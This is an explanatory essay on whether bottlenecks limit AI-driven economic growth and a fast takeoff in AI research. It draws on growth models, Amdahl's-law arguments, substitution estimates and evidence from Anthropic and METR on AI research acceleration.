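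The other version assumes that the whole economy improves like computer manufacturing, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May give higher figures for this case, including 13% growth in 2040.

The opening rate of 4.2% is about twice the latest yearly gain in American output per hour, so the fast case does not describe today's economy. Still, even a model built around weak links can produce a growth explosion within 35 years. Jones calls this outcome explosive "but slowly", and compares it with self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than twenty years since an early robot race in 2005.

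Jones also argues that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. When every link is necessary, breaking one can do enormous damage. Someone with an AI that excelled only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had raised growth much.

### Has AI broken the pattern?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts its forecasts. Coey sees an AI agent that writes software as more like an extra worker than a better tool, and suggests adding such digital workers to the model as a separate input, which companies could increase by investing and so ease the shortage of human labour.

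In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, machines are already perfect substitutes for people within each task, and companies can buy more of them. A digital worker would behave like a machine that suddenly became good at many tasks. It would change the forecast only by speeding up automation or by taking over tasks that the model leaves to people for decades. So the objection is mostly about how fast automation will happen.

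Coey also points out that research in the model improves machines by the same proportion at every task, even though firms have the most to gain from improving them at the bottlenecks. Past automation rates already reflect that incentive. Automation would outpace the historical trend only if the incentive became stronger or AI made it easier to act on.

The assumption about ideas may be more vulnerable. Jones and Tonetti set φ in the idea production function at −2, so new ideas quickly get harder to find. Coey thinks AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the model, growth explodes if an overall measure of feedback exceeds 1. This measure is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast case. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase it to about 1.4 in the slow case, so growth would eventually explode there too, though not necessarily soon.

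An earlier essay by Coey (2025) argues that economists should worry less about measured growth, because even if Baumol's mechanism brings growth down to zero, people may be far richer by then. The warning is fair, but Coey's simplest example, with houses and computer code in equal amounts, is Baumol's fixed-ratio case, in which output only doubles. To become much richer than that, people would need to value code for its own sake or find ways to use it in place of houses. Coey expects innovation to create such substitutes, which amounts to expecting σ to rise.

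Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fast case. McCluskey argues mainly that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Jones and Tonetti expect people to still do some work for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building. McCluskey thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

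This forecast depends on robots, which McCluskey expects to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. McCluskey interprets the slow case as placing this in the 2040s or later. The evidence for the forecast is mostly rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, with some demonstrations of robot dexterity. This supports faster automation of office work more strongly than it supports robot electricians by 2030.

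McCluskey believes the model would produce forecasts similar to his if he used his own assumptions. He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That would be true of σ between human tasks and other tasks. But McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and the strength of that limit would depend on how easily other inputs could replace energy.

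## Bottlenecks in AI research and the case against a fast takeoff

The feedback loop between AI and research also applies to AI research itself, with each better system helping to build the next. Such an intelligence explosion could lead to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Sceptics answer with Amdahl's arithmetic, and their argument has three premises:

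1. AI research has many essential steps, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging results.
2. AI will speed up some of these steps far more than others.
3. When every step is essential, the slowest ones limit the whole.

If so, the feedback loop weakens as the slow steps take up more of the time. People disagree about which steps will stay slow and for how long, but few dispute the arithmetic.

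Slow productivity growth in building houses and caring for the sick could hold back GDP growth even if AI research ran a hundred times faster. The case against a fast takeoff is therefore separate from the claim that GDP growth will stay modest, though writers often merge the two. Evidence from farms and car factories bears much more on the claim about GDP than on the claim about research.

### From the economy to the laboratory

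In 2023, Ramani, a journalist, and Wang, an AI researcher, published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* in The Gradient. Their main concern was GDP. They imagined an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, and argued that making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of that economy. They applied the same reasoning to invention. If AI summarises scientific papers but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how fast research can go.

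Some of their supporting examples no longer hold. They cited the failure to build AI drivers, the impracticality of spending hundreds of billions of dollars more on hardware, and OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, companies spend hundreds of billions on hardware, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Their points about regulation and physical work have held up better because they didn't depend on what a particular model could do.

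The economist Matt Clancy made a more precise case the same year in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. He supposes that every step of invention takes 1% more hours each year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the steps each year and the freed workers move to the remaining steps, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Automating half the steps at once would only double the pace of invention. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or complete.

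Besiroglu replied that partial automation could still raise output 10- to 100-fold, even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. If those tasks account for three quarters of spending, the ceiling formula for full reallocation requires a σ of about 0.4 to 0.7 for gains that large. At σ = 0, the limit would be fourfold. He also argued, as Coey later did, that firms have the most to gain from automating the bottlenecks. Clancy answered that firms had always had this incentive, and growth had never accelerated in response.

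The case against a fast takeoff depends largely on the pace of automation, which in coding has been much faster than 1% a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of its new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Coding is only one part of research, and it suits AI unusually well. Still, history is a poor guide to how long a given step of AI research will need people.

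### Milestones that include the hardest step

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes a takeoff through a series of milestones. A "superhuman coder" makes AI research about 5 times faster, a "superhuman AI researcher" 25 times, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" 250 times. One objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that if AI gives hardly any help with just 1% of the work, research cannot go more than about 100 times faster, which rules out a speedup of 250.

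Defenders of the scenario reply that the milestones already include the hardest step. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and more cheaply. Suppose it works 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it is no better than people at that last 1% of the work, it finishes that part 30 times as fast, so the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000.

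This answers the objection as stated, but leaves open how long AI will take to reach the milestone. Before then, having many fast agents may help little with tasks that AI does badly. A million fast agents with poor judgement about which experiment to run next could waste a lot of computing power. The job may also extend beyond research, since building a model involves gathering data and running very large computer systems. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

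Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, expects such friction to grow as AI takes on more of the research. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He thinks using three or four agents is a large gain for a researcher, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Company leaders would also still have to decide which projects get scarce computing power. Lambert therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

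If AI could choose the tasks and judge the results, the human supervisor would no longer be a bottleneck. Lambert thinks the agents would soon run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. His case depends on judgement and originality remaining hard for AI, rather than on the number of steps in research.

### How progress depends on what AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 growth paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, offers a way to quantify this argument. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. Progress per dollar depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and σ.

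When machines get slightly better at their tasks, each 1% improvement speeds up progress by s%, where s is machines' share of research spending. In the United States and other rich countries that share is about a third, so machines that are 10% better speed up progress by about 3%. For larger improvements, the speedup per 1% is smaller, because spending shifts towards the people doing the remaining tasks.

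With σ at 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research only 2.25 times faster. "Machines" here includes microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI does only half of what machines do, infinite intelligence would speed up research by just 44%.

Benjamin Jones equates Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5 rather than 0. At σ = 0.5, the formula without reallocation gives Amdahl's ceiling, which is 1.5 here. But his laboratory can reallocate its money, so its ceiling is higher.

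Taking over more human tasks has a much larger effect. If machines start with half of all tasks and a third of spending, and σ is 0.5, the model gives these speedups:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
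| All | 22.5 | 225 | no ceiling |

However capable AI is, it cannot make research ten times faster until it does just over half of the tasks that people do now. If it does 90% of them, a speedup of more than 200 times becomes possible. The model therefore supports scepticism about a fast takeoff if AI stays narrow, but supports it much less if AI can do nearly every kind of research task.

These are initial speedups, and they fade in fields where ideas get harder to find. The choice of σ is also uncertain. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones found a median σ of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with every field below 1. But the study compared people in research teams, so it is weak evidence about how well AI can make up for missing people or experiments.

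Benjamin Jones expects the limits to vary by field. Superintelligence could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps not drug development, which needs many physical experiments. He adds that the economy has a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps limit each field of research and slow-moving fields limit the economy. If AI research is more like mathematics than drug development, it could advance rapidly without GDP doing the same.

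### Researchers and computing power

AI research is mostly software, but its experiments need large amounts of computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this need as something that could dampen an acceleration. Suppose AI replaces every researcher while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ between researchers and computing power is below 1, even unlimited numbers of AI researchers could raise the pace only to a ceiling. Better software alone would then produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. If σ is 1 or more, good researchers can make up for having few experiments by choosing and designing them better, and the loop may keep going.

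AI companies' past spending gives a rough way to estimate this σ. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the question is how far companies have shifted towards it. Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 yield two contradictory answers:

| How the estimate counts computing power | Estimated σ | Standard error, allowing for poor data |
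|---|---|---|
| Total computing power for research | 2.58 | 0.68 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.30 |

A σ below zero is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean fixed proportions.

Both estimates reflect the rapid growth in companies' spending on computing power. Each calculation became cheaper, and companies bought so many more that computing power seems to be replacing researchers. But the largest models also grew, which made each full-sized experiment more expensive. If those are the experiments that matter, companies paid more because they had no substitute for them.

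There is some reason to prefer the lower estimate. Adjusting for the size of the largest models changes the answer completely, which should not happen if total computing power were the right measure. However, the data assume that every company's research computing was a constant multiple of its training computing, based on one ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption nearly fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, so the data cannot settle the question. AI might also loosen the limit by learning to use small experiments to predict how large models behave.

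### What has happened at Anthropic

The best current evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March, the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as they would without AI.

Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and suspects that the survey answer is somewhat high too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the company had worded the question and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI systems, had earlier criticised another of the company's staff surveys for its sample size and framing. Controlled trials would be better, but they have become hard to run.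 When METR (2026) tried to compare developers with and without AI, many refused to take part because they did not want to work without it.

We can still infer something about researchers' output from the amount of code they write. In a July note, METR (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. With σ = 1, eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes with σ (it is 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 2), because with a lower σ, coding must have sped up more before researchers wanted eight times as much code. The assumption about time matters more. If coding used to take only a quarter of researchers' time, they become 1.7 times as productive at σ = 1.

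The bottleneck has already moved. Anthropic says its staff now struggle to review all the code and have far more ideas than the company can pursue. In line with Besiroglu's argument about incentives, the company now has Claude review proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which helps with the new bottleneck but still leaves many bugs for people to catch.

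None of these figures measures the overall pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer, because the evaluators looked at how fast the company's models were improving. They spent eleven weeks with internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

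This is evidence against bottlenecks tight enough to prevent any acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubling is weak evidence of where a ceiling might lie, because early gains look much the same whatever σ is.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This does not refute the sceptics, because it assumes the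 acceleration will keep compounding, which their argument gives reason to doubt.

How much of the doubling came from AI is also in dispute. The evaluators' tentative figure is about 80%, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that companies use for experiments. He uses an equation of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

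(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

To double progress, a company needs 3.5 times as much research labour if its computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if its computing power also doubles. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this is taken into account. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without the extra chips.

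The other gap in the evidence is judgement. METR's earlier measurements showed that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured by how long people need, doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are still improving quickly at work with checkable answers, such as coding. The models did worse on less checkable work, which is the kind of weakness Lambert had in mind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful.

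AI's research judgement also shows signs of improvement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. AI can evidently help correct a bad line of research, but these models did not yet match good human judgement.

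### How many researchers can work at once

Even AI with excellent judgement might face a limit on how much research can happen in parallel. The growth models in which freed workers move to the remaining tasks assume that extra research effort always helps. Trammell (2026) questions this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research group Epoch AI. A second factory with the same design as the first doubles the output of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds hardly any knowledge.

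Some steps also have to happen in order. Engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, a training run includes calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. This closely resembles Amdahl's original point about sequential instructions.

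Trammell adds a variable for the technology that lets researchers divide up their work and combine the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual explosion results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

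AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can share code and experiment logs instantly, and a new copy doesn't need years of training. In a promising early experiment at Anthropic, parallel agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

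Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, though its timing is harder to predict than the usual models suggest. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed period to work on it. Researchers could then see at what team size the extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools.
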